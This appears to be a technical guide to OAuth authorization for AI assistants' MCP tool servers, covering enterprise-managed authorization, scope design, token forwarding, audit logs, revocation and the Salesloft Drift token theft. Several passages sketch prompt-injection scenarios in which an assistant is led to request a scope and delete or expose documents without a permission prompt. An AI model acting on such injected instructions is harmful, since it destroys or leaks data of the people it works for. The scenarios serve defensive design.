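grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&audience=<document server's authorization server>
&resource=<address of the document server>
&scope=docs:read docs:write docs:delete
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
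&subject_token=<identity token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
```

The identity provider now applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on the member's group or role. It can refuse the request or grant fewer scopes. If the policy excludes deletion, the decoded ID-JAG might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "<identity provider>",
  "sub": "<the member>",
  "aud": "<document server's authorization server>",
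  "client_id": "<the assistant>",
  "resource": "<address of the document server>",
  "scope": "docs:read docs:write",
  "jti": "<unique identifier>",
  "iat": 1780000000,
  "exp": 1780000300
}
```

This one lasts 300 seconds, as in the draft's sample response. The client can't call tools with it. It has to present the ID-JAG to the authorization server named in `aud`:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: <document server's authorization server>

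grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
&assertion=<the ID-JAG>
```

The authorization server checks the ID-JAG's signature, issuer, audience and expiry. It also checks that `client_id` matches the client sending the request, so a thief would need the client's credentials as well as the ID-JAG. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* tells developers to keep a separate list of trusted identity providers for each customer. With one shared list, one customer's identity provider could sign a statement about another customer's employees.

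If the checks succeed, the authorization server issues an ordinary access token, and the client calls the document server with it. The authorization server may first remove more scopes under its own rules:

| Stage | Scopes |
|---|---|
| The client requests | `docs:read docs:write docs:delete` |
| The identity provider's policy allows | `docs:read docs:write` |
| The authorization server allows for this client | `docs:read` |

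Developers could easily undo the identity provider's decision at this point. Claude's sample request to the authorization server contains its own `scope` parameter alongside the ID-JAG. The authorization server should treat the scopes inside the ID-JAG as the upper limit. If it used the parameter instead, a client could ask again for `docs:delete` and get it. The `scope` field in an ID-JAG is optional, and when an identity provider omits it, the limit depends entirely on the authorization server's own rules.

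Some identity providers can't pass on the `resource` value, and Anthropic advises authorization servers to accept requests without it. If one authorization server serves both the marketing and the personnel document servers, it needs another way to tie a token to the right document server when the value is missing.

### Who supports it

The extension is opt-in for clients, and it works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it. A Model Context Protocol group collects reports on which combinations work.

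| Role | Early adopters |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Okta |
| Clients | Claude, Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work); Visual Studio Code, in preview |
| Servers at the June launch | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear, Supabase |
| Servers added in August | Datadog, Notion, Slack |

Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* lists HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow among the first customers. In July, the Agentic AI Foundation listed Cursor, Docker and Zoom among the clients moving towards the extension.

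WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) dates general availability in Claude to 24 August. It also quotes a caution from Visual Studio Code's release notes that the ID-JAG is an emerging standard without wide adoption. The MCP extension is stable, but the IETF document it builds on is still a draft.

Some clients and servers can't use this method. An authorization server has to know the client before the first ID-JAG arrives, which rules out dynamic registration. Parecki and colleagues advise against using the method for clients that can't keep a secret, and recommend sending those clients' users to an ordinary consent page instead. A tool server that requires no authorization never returns the 401 that starts the exchange.

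### Setting it up in Claude

Claude's name for a connection to a tool server is a connector. An administrator opens the connector in the organisation's settings, chooses "Set up" next to "Managed authorization", and goes through three steps that Anthropic describes:

1. **Connect.** The administrator configures the connector in Okta, turns on managed authorization in the service's own settings, and runs a test.
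2. **Roles.** The administrator selects who gets the connector automatically. Claude treats its built-in roles (User, Admin, Owner and Primary Owner) as one group, while the administrator can select custom roles individually.
3. **Scopes.** The administrator chooses which permissions Claude may request when members connect through the identity provider.

The Scopes step produces one list for all the selected roles, which the administrator can then shorten for a custom role. Suppose the records team needs `docs:delete` and everyone else needs only `docs:read`. The shared list has to include `docs:delete`, and the administrator has to remove it from each of the other roles. Anthropic describes shortening the list only for custom roles, so anyone with the built-in User role would keep the whole list. It is safer to give the connector only to custom roles. Custom roles require an Enterprise plan,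 so on a Team plan one list has to suit everybody.

#### When the list leaves out a scope that a task needs

If the administrator has excluded `docs:delete` and a member asks Claude to delete an old draft, the server returns a 403 that identifies the missing scope. In ordinary step-up authorization, the client would then open a consent page. With managed authorization, the client can only request another token under the same policy. That token will also lack `docs:delete`, so Claude still can't delete the draft.

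Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* asks clients to handle such scope errors gracefully but doesn't specify how. Anthropic's setup guide doesn't describe what the member sees when one occurs. A useful message would explain that company policy excludes the permission, since otherwise the member may keep retrying or needlessly reconnect the server.

The member may also be able to get around the limit if an administrator leaves individual sign-in on alongside managed authorization. Claude then tries managed authorization first and prompts the member to sign in individually if that fails. This fallback keeps a fault at the identity provider from locking everyone out. The guide doesn't specify whether a missing scope also triggers it. But the list from the Scopes step covers only connections through the identity provider, so any member who signs in individually could approve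 `docs:delete` on the ordinary consent page.

An administrator who needs to enforce the limit should therefore require the connector to use the identity provider. The drawback is that members can't make new connections while the identity provider is down. Requiring it also keeps personal accounts out of work tools, because members no longer choose which account to connect.

### Limiting scopes or blocking tools

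Claude's administrators can also set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking `delete_document` looks much like excluding `docs:delete`, since Claude can't delete documents in either case. The two controls act in different places, though, and they fail differently:

| Situation | Scope limit: the token lacks `docs:delete` | Tool block: Claude may not call `delete_document` |
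|---|---|---|
| The model tries to delete a document | The document server refuses the call | Claude has no such tool to call |
| A thief copies the token | The thief can't delete anything | The thief can delete documents if the token has `docs:delete` |
| Members should list documents but not read them | Impossible, because both tools use `docs:read` | Possible |
| One tool both edits and deletes | The server can separate them by checking the arguments | Impossible without blocking both |

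A scope limit is the stronger control if the scopes are fine enough, because it still holds when something goes wrong in the assistant application. A tool block is useful when the scopes are too broad. In an example from Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, members may search Jira but do nothing else there. If someone asks Claude to create a ticket, it replies that it has no tool for that.

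Anthropic enforces tool blocks on its own servers, so they apply to Claude on the web, on phones, in Cowork and in Claude Code. If Claude can't load the settings, it denies access. The blocks don't cover servers that members run on their own computers.

Anthropic's training course for administrators recommends that most organisations begin with read-only connectors and block the tools that write and delete. Blocking these tools makes the assistant read-only, but the token may still allow writing. To make the token read-only as well, the administrator has to remove the write scopes.

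#### How role settings combine

A member can have several roles. For each tool, Claude takes the most permissive setting among them, compares it with the organisation-wide policy, and applies the stricter of the two. Here is the result for `delete_document` and a member of both the legal and records teams:

| Organisation-wide policy | Legal role | Records role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Blocked | Needs approval | Needs approval |
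| Needs approval | Blocked | Always allow | Needs approval |
| Blocked | Blocked | Always allow | Blocked |

The legal team's block has no effect in the first two rows of the table. Only the organisation-wide policy can block a tool for everybody. Role settings don't apply to members who have a built-in role.

When Anthropic introduced these settings, it gave every existing custom role "Always allow" for all connectors so that nobody lost access. New roles start at "Needs approval". A setting for all connectors also covers those the organisation adds later, so a role with "Always allow" for all connectors will get their tools without further review.

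### The equivalent controls in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes role-based access for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces, which determines who may use an app. In Business workspaces, apps are on by default and administrators can switch them off. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, only owners and administrators can add a custom tool server to an Enterprise or Business workspace, and each user must then link an account.

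According to OpenAI, an administrator can use a setting called Action control to allow all of an app's actions, only those that read, or a custom selection. With a custom selection, the administrator also chooses how ChatGPT treats actions that the developer adds later. A workspace that doesn't enable new actions automatically is therefore protected if the document server's developer adds a bulk export tool under `docs:read`. Some apps don't offer Action control.

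OpenAI describes the service provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and the action settings as separate checks. Approving a scope doesn't switch on a new action, and changing the policy for future actions doesn't withdraw consent the provider has already recorded. An administrator who limits the document server to read actions may therefore leave users with tokens that can still write.

Workspace agents, which members build in ChatGPT for particular jobs, need a separate review. An agent's builder chooses its actions and decides when it asks for approval, so the app permissions for ordinary conversations don't apply. The data an agent can reach also depends on how it signs in to each service, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

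### Controls at the service that holds the data

The company can also set limits at the data service. These limits apply to the tool server's own access, which the scopes in the assistant's token don't directly restrict.

Claude's Microsoft 365 connector shows how this works. Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, holds a record of the connector in each customer's tenant, the organisation's separate instance of Microsoft 365. Before anyone can connect, a Global Administrator in Entra has to consent for the whole organisation, according to Anthropic. The administrator can then narrow access in two ways:

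- To limit who can connect, the administrator sets "Assignment required?" to "Yes" and lists the permitted users or groups. Anthropic warns that the connector has two entries in Entra, one for its server and one for its client, and that both need the same list.
- To limit what the connector can reach, the administrator revokes individual permissions. Without `Mail.Read`, Claude can't use Outlook mail. Without `Sites.Read.All`, it can't use SharePoint.

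`Sites.Read.All` is a broad permission, but SharePoint search requires it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026). An administrator can't limit Claude's search to one SharePoint site by revoking this permission, because search would stop working everywhere.

When that article appeared in April 2026, the connector could only read. Anthropic now lists eight write permissions, which cover sending mail, changing files and calendars, and posting chat messages. Tenants that approved the connector before this change stay read-only until they approve the new permissions. Anthropic warns that if an administrator approves the write permissions for the whole tenant, write actions become available to everyone there who uses the remote connector.

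The connector uses delegated permissions, so it can do only what both its scopes and the signed-in user's rights allow. For most employees, `Files.ReadWrite.All` therefore covers the files they can already change. An IT administrator may have rights over much more, and the security blog ad-cloud-sec points out that the same scopes then give the connector wider access. Administrators can avoid this by connecting the assistant to an account without administrative roles.

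Google Workspace has long had a similar control, with which administrators can block a third-party application or limit the Google services it may reach.

### What Microsoft 365 apps ask administrators to approve

Central approval works only if administrators can judge what an application requests. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Permissions* for third-party Microsoft 365 apps in general, not only AI assistants. They found 8,232 apps in Microsoft's marketplace, but its public data doesn't include the apps' full permissions. To get those, they queried other Microsoft stores, installed apps automatically in a test tenant, and obtained a list from their university, whose tenant has more than 35,000 users. This gave them 1,069 apps with both a usable description and a list of permissions.

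The team sorted these apps into 24 groups by purpose and used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their group. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. Two examples show what an administrator might miss:

- Officely, a desk-booking tool, requested permission to add or remove members in any chat and delete any chat message across the organisation.
- The project-management service monday.com requested permission to change how every user in the organisation proves their identity at sign-in.

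The 13% doesn't measure how many apps request too much, because the methods compare each app with similar ones and miss excessive requests that are common to a whole group. HubSpot and Applauz, both described as notification tools, requested permission to read Teams conversations, but neither stood out because many other notification apps did the same. The methods also flagged apps for using permissions limited to a single team or chat because so few apps use them, even though administrators should prefer these narrow permissions.

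Longo and colleagues examined eight flagged apps by hand and report that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify. Their descriptions support that conclusion for only four apps. Of the other four, one requested too little, two used the narrow permissions just described, and one had broad permissions that suited its purpose. The study didn't test what any app did with its access.

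Missing permission information may be a bigger problem for administrators than the unusual apps. Some of the apps outside the final sample request no permissions, but for many others an administrator can't see the list of permissions before installation. In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its baseline settings so that an administrator, not the user, has to approve third-party apps.

### What changes when members no longer see a consent page

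Central control helps with the problems it was designed for. Carleton describes companies where each employee had to authorize every server and could connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The workarounds were sometimes worse than a broad grant. In a statement published by Anthropic, Supabase's security chief recalled that using Supabase through Claude had required being an organisation owner or giving everyone on the team personal access tokens. In *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server*, cemal_kilic and gregnr (2026) explain that with managed authorization, each person's access follows their existing Supabase permissions.

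Members lose the chance to choose an account, decline a scope or notice that the assistant now has access to their documents. WorkOS warns that servers must instead take these choices from the identity provider's data. A server that matches members to accounts incorrectly may give a new employee two separate identities. MCP's documentation advises servers to match on the stable user identifier and use the email address only to find older accounts.

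Many people approve permission requests without reading them, so the consent page at first connection may not have been much of a safeguard. Losing the later prompts matters more. When a server returns a 401 for a protected tool, Claude obtains a token through the identity provider and retries the call without showing the member anything. A client could handle a 403 for a missing scope the same way. If company policy allows `docs:delete`, a prompt injection could then lead the model to request the scope, receive it and delete a contract before anyone saw a permission prompt. Setting `delete_document` to "Needs approval" would restore that check, because Claude would have to ask the member before calling it.

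The administrator's choice also affects far more people than a single user's consent. Suppose ten people in the records team need to delete documents. With individual step-up authorization, employees get `docs:delete` only if they try to delete something and approve the request. If the administrator includes it for all 2,000 employees, 1,990 of them may have a permission they don't need, and a prompt injection in a document that everyone reads could cause any of their assistants to delete documents. A custom role for the records team avoids this, but the administrator has to maintain another role.

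The people who manage these roles need limits too. In Claude, anyone with full control of the "Identity & Access" settings can edit their own role and widen their access. Anthropic advises companies to reserve that permission for trusted security and IT administrators.

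## Tracing actions and withdrawing access

Suppose the document server keeps its files with a separate storage company. When an assistant calls `read_document`, the server fetches the file from that company's API, known as an upstream service. The upstream service also requires a token. Forwarding the token that the assistant sent with the call would save the developer from setting up OAuth a second time.

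MCP forbids this. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026, a tool server may accept only tokens meant for its own resources and may not pass on any others. The security guide gives several reasons, which apply to the document server as follows:

- If the storage service accepts the assistant's token, the assistant can call it directly. It then bypasses the document server's scope checks, rate limits and logs.
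- The storage service's log may attribute a request to the wrong source, because the document server sent it with someone else's token.
- A thief who steals the token from one service can use it at every other service that accepts it.
- A server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and separate tokens make those easier to add.

Instead, the document server acts as an OAuth client of the storage service and gets its own token there:

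| | The assistant's token | The document server's upstream token |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The document server's authorization server | The storage service's authorization server |
| Audience | The document server | The storage service |
| Scope | `docs:read` | `storage.read` |
| Who uses it | The assistant | The document server |

Each service can now check that a token is meant for it, and each log names the program that actually sent the request.

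### A narrow scope in front of a broad credential

OAuth doesn't keep the two scopes in proportion. peteski22 (2025) complained that MCP's June 2025 revision banned forwarding tokens without providing a standard way to authenticate upstream. The July 2026 text lets a server act as an OAuth client upstream but leaves the developer to choose the upstream scopes.

A common workaround is to have each user create a personal access token, which the server stores under the user's ID. Each call then appears in the log under the right person. But according to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), these tokens often allow far more than the assistant needs, last too long, and end up in a database column or a file.

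Suppose the document server stores a `storage.full` token for every user. Even if a user approves only `docs:read` and the consent page correctly describes what the assistant may do, the document server can still delete all of that user's files. If the developer forgets to protect `delete_document`, the storage service won't stop the call. If someone breaks into the document server, they get full access to every user's files, including those of users who approved only reading.

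To avoid this, the developer can extend the scope table from the design stage with a column for the upstream service:

| Scope at the document server | What the server does upstream | Upstream scope |
|---|---|---|
| `docs:read` | Lists and fetches files | `storage.read` |
| `docs:write` | Uploads a new version | `storage.write` |
| `docs:delete` | Deletes a file | `storage.delete` |
| `docs:share` | Changes who can open a file | `storage.permissions` |
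| `docs:admin` | Changes the retention period | `storage.retention` |

The server should request an upstream scope only after the user has approved the matching scope for an assistant. For each call, it should use a token with only the permissions that call needs.

Real services often offer broader scopes than these. If the storage company offers only `storage.read` and `storage.full`, the last four rows all need `storage.full`. The developer can still keep two tokens and use the read-only one for reading. The server then holds no `storage.full` token for users who have never asked an assistant to change anything.

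### A gateway with separate tokens

Zuplo's *Authentication overview* describes a gateway that sits between assistants and other companies' tool servers, such as those of Linear, Stripe and Notion. The gateway issues its own access token to the assistant. The first time a user's call needs a particular tool server, the gateway returns an error with a web address where the user can authorize the gateway at that server. The gateway then encrypts and stores the resulting token for that user, renews it when necessary and attaches it to later requests to that server. It never passes this token to the assistant or the assistant's token to the tool server.

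This follows the rule, but the gateway has only one scope for assistants, `mcp:tools`. The gateway checks each token's audience, so a token works for only one upstream server. Within that server, the scope doesn't separate reading an issue from deleting one. The upstream scopes, which are configured separately, have to do that. If they include write access, an assistant that only needs to read gets it too. Zuplo expects to add more scopes later.

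### A server that passes the client's token on

Apollo's server breaks the rule. According to Apollo GraphQL, it currently sends the client's token directly to the upstream GraphQL API. Judging by the setup instructions, this seems convenient for developers. They enter the same identity provider's details in the tool server and in the router in front of the API, so the API can apply its existing rules to the user's own token, and they don't have to obtain or store a second one.

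Forwarding a token from the tool server to the API is difficult because of the token's audience, meaning the services it is intended for. Each service should reject a token meant only for the other, so forwarding works only if the token names both services or one of them accepts tokens meant for the other. Apollo's sample configuration accepts tokens addressed to either of two services, whose example names suggest an API and a tool server. An application with a token for only the API could therefore also use it at the tool server.

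The problem is more serious when the tool server requires a scope that the API doesn't check. An assistant with only `user:write` can't call Apollo's `DeleteUser` tool, which also requires `admin`, but it could send its token straight to the API and delete the user if the API doesn't check for `admin` itself.

Apollo GraphQL partly addresses this by advising developers to skip the audience check only if they trust every token from their authorization servers, whatever its intended audience. It also advises them to disable the server-wide scope requirement only if downstream services handle authorization or if they rely entirely on requirements for individual tools. Anyone who runs this server should also enforce every scope in the API, which Apollo's router can do. That would close the `DeleteUser` gap, but the design would still break MCP's rule, which applies even when the tool server and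 the API belong to the same company.

### Naming the assistant as well as the user

If the document server and the storage service trust the same authorization server, the document server can trade the assistant's token for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define this procedure, called token exchange. The request might look like this (client authentication omitted, special characters left unencoded):

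```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: <authorization server>

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=<address of the storage service>
&scope=storage.read
&subject_token=<the assistant's access token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=<token that identifies the document server>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
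```

The document server sends the assistant's token to the authorization server, not to the storage service. The document server should also authenticate itself, since otherwise anyone who stole the assistant's token could exchange it for others. The new token can carry fewer permissions than the old one and be very short-lived, lasting one minute in the RFC's main example.

The authorization server can issue two kinds of token. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user:

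```
{
  "sub": "<the user>",
  "aud": "<storage service>",
  "scope": "storage.delete"
}
```

With delegation, the token also has an actor claim, `act`, which names whoever is acting for the user:

```
{
  "sub": "<the user>",
  "aud": "<storage service>",
  "scope": "storage.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "<document server>",
    "act": { "sub": "<the assistant>" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` is the current actor, and the inner one is an earlier actor in the chain. Suppose a contract is deleted. With the first token, the storage service's log records a deletion by the user. With the second, it records a deletion by the document server, acting for the user after a request from the assistant. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that agents should never impersonate users and should have their own identities, partly so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

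The inner claim helps investigators but doesn't control access. Under RFC 8693, the storage service must base its access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. To keep one assistant from deleting files, a company has to enforce the restriction at the document server or the authorization server.

The authorization server also needs to know which assistant is acting, and the client ID may not be enough. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that one client registration can cover several agents, so a company's scheduling agent and research agent might share a client ID. Under the draft, tokens would name the agent, state which system assigned the name and preferably mark the agent as an AI. Each organisation would still decide which agents may act for which users. The draft is one person's proposal to the IETF, and its April version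 was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

The core MCP specification doesn't require any of this. Its list of standards omits RFC 8693, and it has no rule about actor claims. Tabata's review of the July changes doesn't mention such a rule either. Enterprise-Managed Authorization uses token exchange, but its ID-JAG identifies the assistant by client ID. An ordinary access token often contains both the user and the client ID, so a tool server can usually record both. The assistant's identity tends to get lost when the tool server calls an upstream service.

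### What to put in the log

The Model Context Protocol's security guide tells servers to log each request for more permissions, with the scopes requested, the scopes granted and an identifier that links related events. A useful entry for a tool call contains somewhat more:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| User | The token's `iss` and `sub` | Two issuers may use the same identifier for different people |
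| Client | The assistant's client ID | Separates the assistant from the user's other applications |
| Tool and target | `edit_document`, the contract | Records what happened, and to which document |
| Scope requested | `docs:write` | Shows what the call needed |
| Scope granted | `docs:read docs:write` | Shows what else the assistant could have done |
| Linking identifier | `c-7f31` | Connects a refusal, an approval and a retry |
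| Time and result | 14:03, succeeded | Puts the events in order |

The log should never contain the token itself, because attackers steal tokens from logs. If the token has a unique identifier, the server can record that instead.

When the assistant fixes the contract's typos, the linked entries might read:

| Recorded by | Event | Scope requested | Scope granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document server | Refused `edit_document` | `docs:write` | `docs:read` |
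| Authorization server | User approved the request | `docs:read docs:write` | `docs:read docs:write` |
| Document server | Ran `edit_document` | `docs:write` | `docs:read docs:write` |
| Storage service | Stored a new version | `storage.write` | `storage.write` |

Three different companies may keep the records of the first refusal, the consent page and the upstream call. OAuth has no standard field for an identifier that links these records, so investigators may have to match entries by user, client and time.

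If the document server had only `docs:*`, the first two rows wouldn't exist, because the assistant would have held permission to edit since it first connected. The third row would show `docs:*` as both requested and granted, and so would the entry for every other call:

| Call | Log with separate scopes | Log with `docs:*` |
|---|---|---|
| `read_document` | Needed `docs:read`, approved on Monday | Needed `docs:*`, approved on Monday |
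| `edit_document` | Needed `docs:write`, approved on Tuesday | Needed `docs:*`, approved on Monday |
| `delete_document` | Needed `docs:delete`, approved on Wednesday | Needed `docs:*`, approved on Monday |

The tool's name still shows that the assistant deleted something, but the log no longer shows whether or when the user agreed to deletion in particular. Zuplo's gateway has the same limitation as long as every token carries only `mcp:tools`.

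### Reviewing unused scopes

Since grants only grow under MCP's union rule, someone has to prune them. The security guide doesn't set out a procedure for this, but a server's operator can build one from the log:

1. List every grant with its user, client, scopes and approval dates, and note whether it includes a refresh token.
2. For each scope, find the last successful call that needed it. The scopes in the token are no help here, because a token with `docs:delete` carries that scope even when the assistant is only reading.
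3. Set a time limit for each scope according to the harm it could do, such as 14 days without use for deletion and 90 for reading.
4. Ask users about rare but regular tasks, such as a yearly clear-out.
5. Replace each oversized grant with a smaller one.
6. Remove any upstream permissions that the smaller grant no longer needs.

Take the user who approved reading on Monday, editing on Tuesday and deletion on Wednesday. Four weeks later, the review might find:

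| Scope | Last needed | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs:read` | Yesterday | 90 days | Keep |
| `docs:write` | 6 days ago | 30 days | Keep |
| `docs:delete` | 28 days ago | 14 days | Remove |

Step 5 requires the operator to revoke the grant and have the user authorize a new one with the shorter list. OAuth lets a client request fewer scopes when it refreshes a token, but the refresh token keeps the original ones, so anyone who stole it could still get `docs:delete`. The client also has to remove `docs:delete` from its own record, or it will request the scope again at the next step-up. If an administrator provisions the grant, the scope also has to be removed from the organisation's policy.

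### Revoking a grant

Removing a connection in the assistant's settings may only delete the assistant's copy of the tokens. A thief's copy would still work. To end the access itself, the operators of the services involved should take these steps:

1. **Revoke the refresh token** at the authorization server, so that nobody can use it to get new access tokens.
2. **Block the access token.** A tool server that only checks a token's signature and expiry will accept it until it expires. The server can refuse that token by its identifier, or ask the authorization server whether it is still valid.
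3. **Delete the recorded consent.** Otherwise the authorization server may approve the same client again without showing the user a page.
4. **Revoke the upstream tokens** and delete the tool server's stored copies. Jones and colleagues note that token exchange doesn't closely link the old and new tokens, so revoking one doesn't necessarily revoke the other.
5. **Test the result.** A tool call with the old access token should return a 401, and an attempt to use the refresh token should fail.

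RFC 7009 defines a standard way for clients to revoke tokens. MCP's list of standards doesn't include it, so a client can't assume that every authorization server supports it, though Zuplo's gateway does.

Zuplo's default token lifetimes show why an operator withdrawing access should revoke the refresh token first. An access token lasts 15 minutes and a refresh token about 10 years. If the operator blocks only the access token, whoever holds the refresh token can immediately get a new access token. Zuplo chose the long refresh token lifetime because a company's identity provider is supposed to decide how long a user stays signed in, but customers can shorten that lifetime.

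To guard against theft, the gateway rotates refresh tokens and revokes the whole grant if anyone presents an old one after a short grace period. If a thief and the assistant both use the same token, one of them will soon trigger this safeguard. But if the user has stopped using the assistant, only the thief presents the token, so the safeguard never triggers. Unused grants therefore deserve particular attention in a review.

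### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that the sales software firm Salesloft makes for company websites. Like an MCP server, Drift held credentials that gave it lasting permission to read other companies' data.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the data theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported records from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support data, and searched those records for passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that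 it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company. Its timeline shows how little time the theft itself took:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attacker signs in with a stolen credential and lists every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 13–16 August | The attacker studies the support cases and counts accounts, contacts and users |
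| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The attacker had deleted the export job, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the export from the remaining logs. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them into support requests, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of those tokens.

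Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens, but only three days after Cloudflare's data was stolen. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift without telling them their tokens had been stolen. A customer who reconnected would have had no reason to search the logs or replace exposed passwords.

Neither Google nor Cloudflare names the scopes that Drift held, so we can't tell exactly how much narrower ones would have helped. At Cloudflare, the credential could list every type of record and read several of them. If Drift only needed to create new cases, limiting it to that would have blocked the export. If it also needed to look up existing cases, a scope for reading cases would probably have covered all of them, and the attacker could have taken the same text. Narrower access could still have protected other records,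 such as the list of users.

A theft from April 2026 shows the value of narrower scopes. An employee of the hosting company Vercel had signed up for a consumer product from Context.ai with a work account and approved "Allow All" permissions. According to Field Effect, an attacker then appears to have used a stolen OAuth token to get into the employee's Google Workspace account. If the employee had approved access to only one calendar, the same token would have exposed only that calendar.

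Narrower scopes wouldn't have kept the attackers out of Salesloft's systems or stopped them from using the stolen tokens on their own machines. The attackers also tried a token belonging to Okta, an identity company that used Drift, but failed because Okta had limited the token to approved network addresses, according to Trend Micro. Okta also recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a key held by the client. This would stop a thief who has only the token, but not one who finds the key stored next to it.

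## Deciding which of several sufficient grants is smallest

To request a narrow grant, a developer has to know which of two grants is narrower. Access to one calendar is clearly narrower than "Allow All", but it is harder to compare three narrow scopes with `read:all`, as in the earlier WunderGraph example. An MCP scope challenge lists only one set of scopes, so if several sets would work, the server's developer chooses for every user.

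### When one grant is smaller than another

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, offers a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous a scope is:

- `M(s)` is the set of operations that scope `s` permits.
- `A(F)`, the reach of a grant `F`, is the union of `M(s)` over all the scopes in `F`.
- `F` is sufficient for a task `T`, itself a set of operations, if `T ⊆ A(F)`.
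- `F` is smaller than another grant `G` if `A(F)` lies inside `A(G)` and the two differ.

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. A task can have more than one minimal grant. Suppose the document server's developer had designed its scopes around jobs instead of operations:

| Scope | List | Read | Edit | Share | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docs:editor` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
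| `docs:publisher` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `docs:manager` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that summarises a contract needs to list and read documents, and `docs:editor`, `docs:publisher` and `docs:manager` all permit that. `docs:manager` isn't minimal, because it permits everything the other two do, plus deletion. `docs:editor` and `docs:publisher` each permit something the other doesn't, so both are minimal and neither is smaller. Counting tools doesn't help to choose between them, since each permits three. A prompt injection could corrupt the contract if the assistant has `docs:editor`, or give an outsider access to it if the assistant has `docs:publisher`.

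The original `docs:read` scope would solve the problem, because both of the other scopes include everything it permits. The server's developer can add such a scope, but an administrator who connects an assistant to another company's service has to choose from the scopes that company offers.

### How often Microsoft and Google leave a choice

Xu applied the definition to two published tables. Google's table lists the scopes that permit each of 23,852 methods (individual operations) in 517 APIs. Nearly half the methods accept any one of several scopes. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data. It has 919 permissions and 22,305 entries for endpoints, the addresses at which a program can perform operations.

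Neither table shows what people ask assistants to do, so Xu generated tasks from the way each company organises its API. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one type of object, provided there are between 2 and 25 with scopes. A Graph task consists of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. Xu also drew random sets of methods from individual Google APIs. A program then found every minimal grant for each task:

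| Tasks | Number | Share with no unique smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of 2, 3 or 5 methods | 8,340 of each size | 3.4–4.0% |

The first row is the closest to an assistant that works for an employee. Google's much lower rate probably reflects its finer scopes.

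These percentages describe the tables rather than real use, since a resource task may include both reading and deleting when a user only wants to read. The personal-account row has too few tasks to support a precise rate. The 147 affected tasks in the first row lead to only 51 distinct sets of competing grants, so the cases overlap. Xu's method ignores limits to particular files or sites, and taking them into account could only make more grants impossible to rank. A third collection, of 1,500 tasks from 1,263 other API descriptions, produced no such cases, but those descriptions mostly record how a program signs in, not what it may do afterwards.

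For 27.5% of the distinct sets in the first row, the widest minimal grant reaches more than ten times as many endpoints as the narrowest. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an application can use a minimal grant that reaches 6 endpoints or one that reaches 265.

### Comparing grants on several measures

When neither grant contains the other, a reviewer has to compare them some other way. Xu's example is the task of reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes are minimal:

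| Measure | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 286 | 565 | `bigquery` |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
| Remaining methods | 142 | 504 | `bigquery` |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 | `bigquery` |

`cloud-platform.read-only` is the better choice for an administrator who fears that a prompt injection will alter data, and `bigquery` is better for one who fears a leak from another Google service. Some of the 61 changes that the read-only scope permits may be harmless queries, because Xu identifies changes from the HTTP verb and the method's name.

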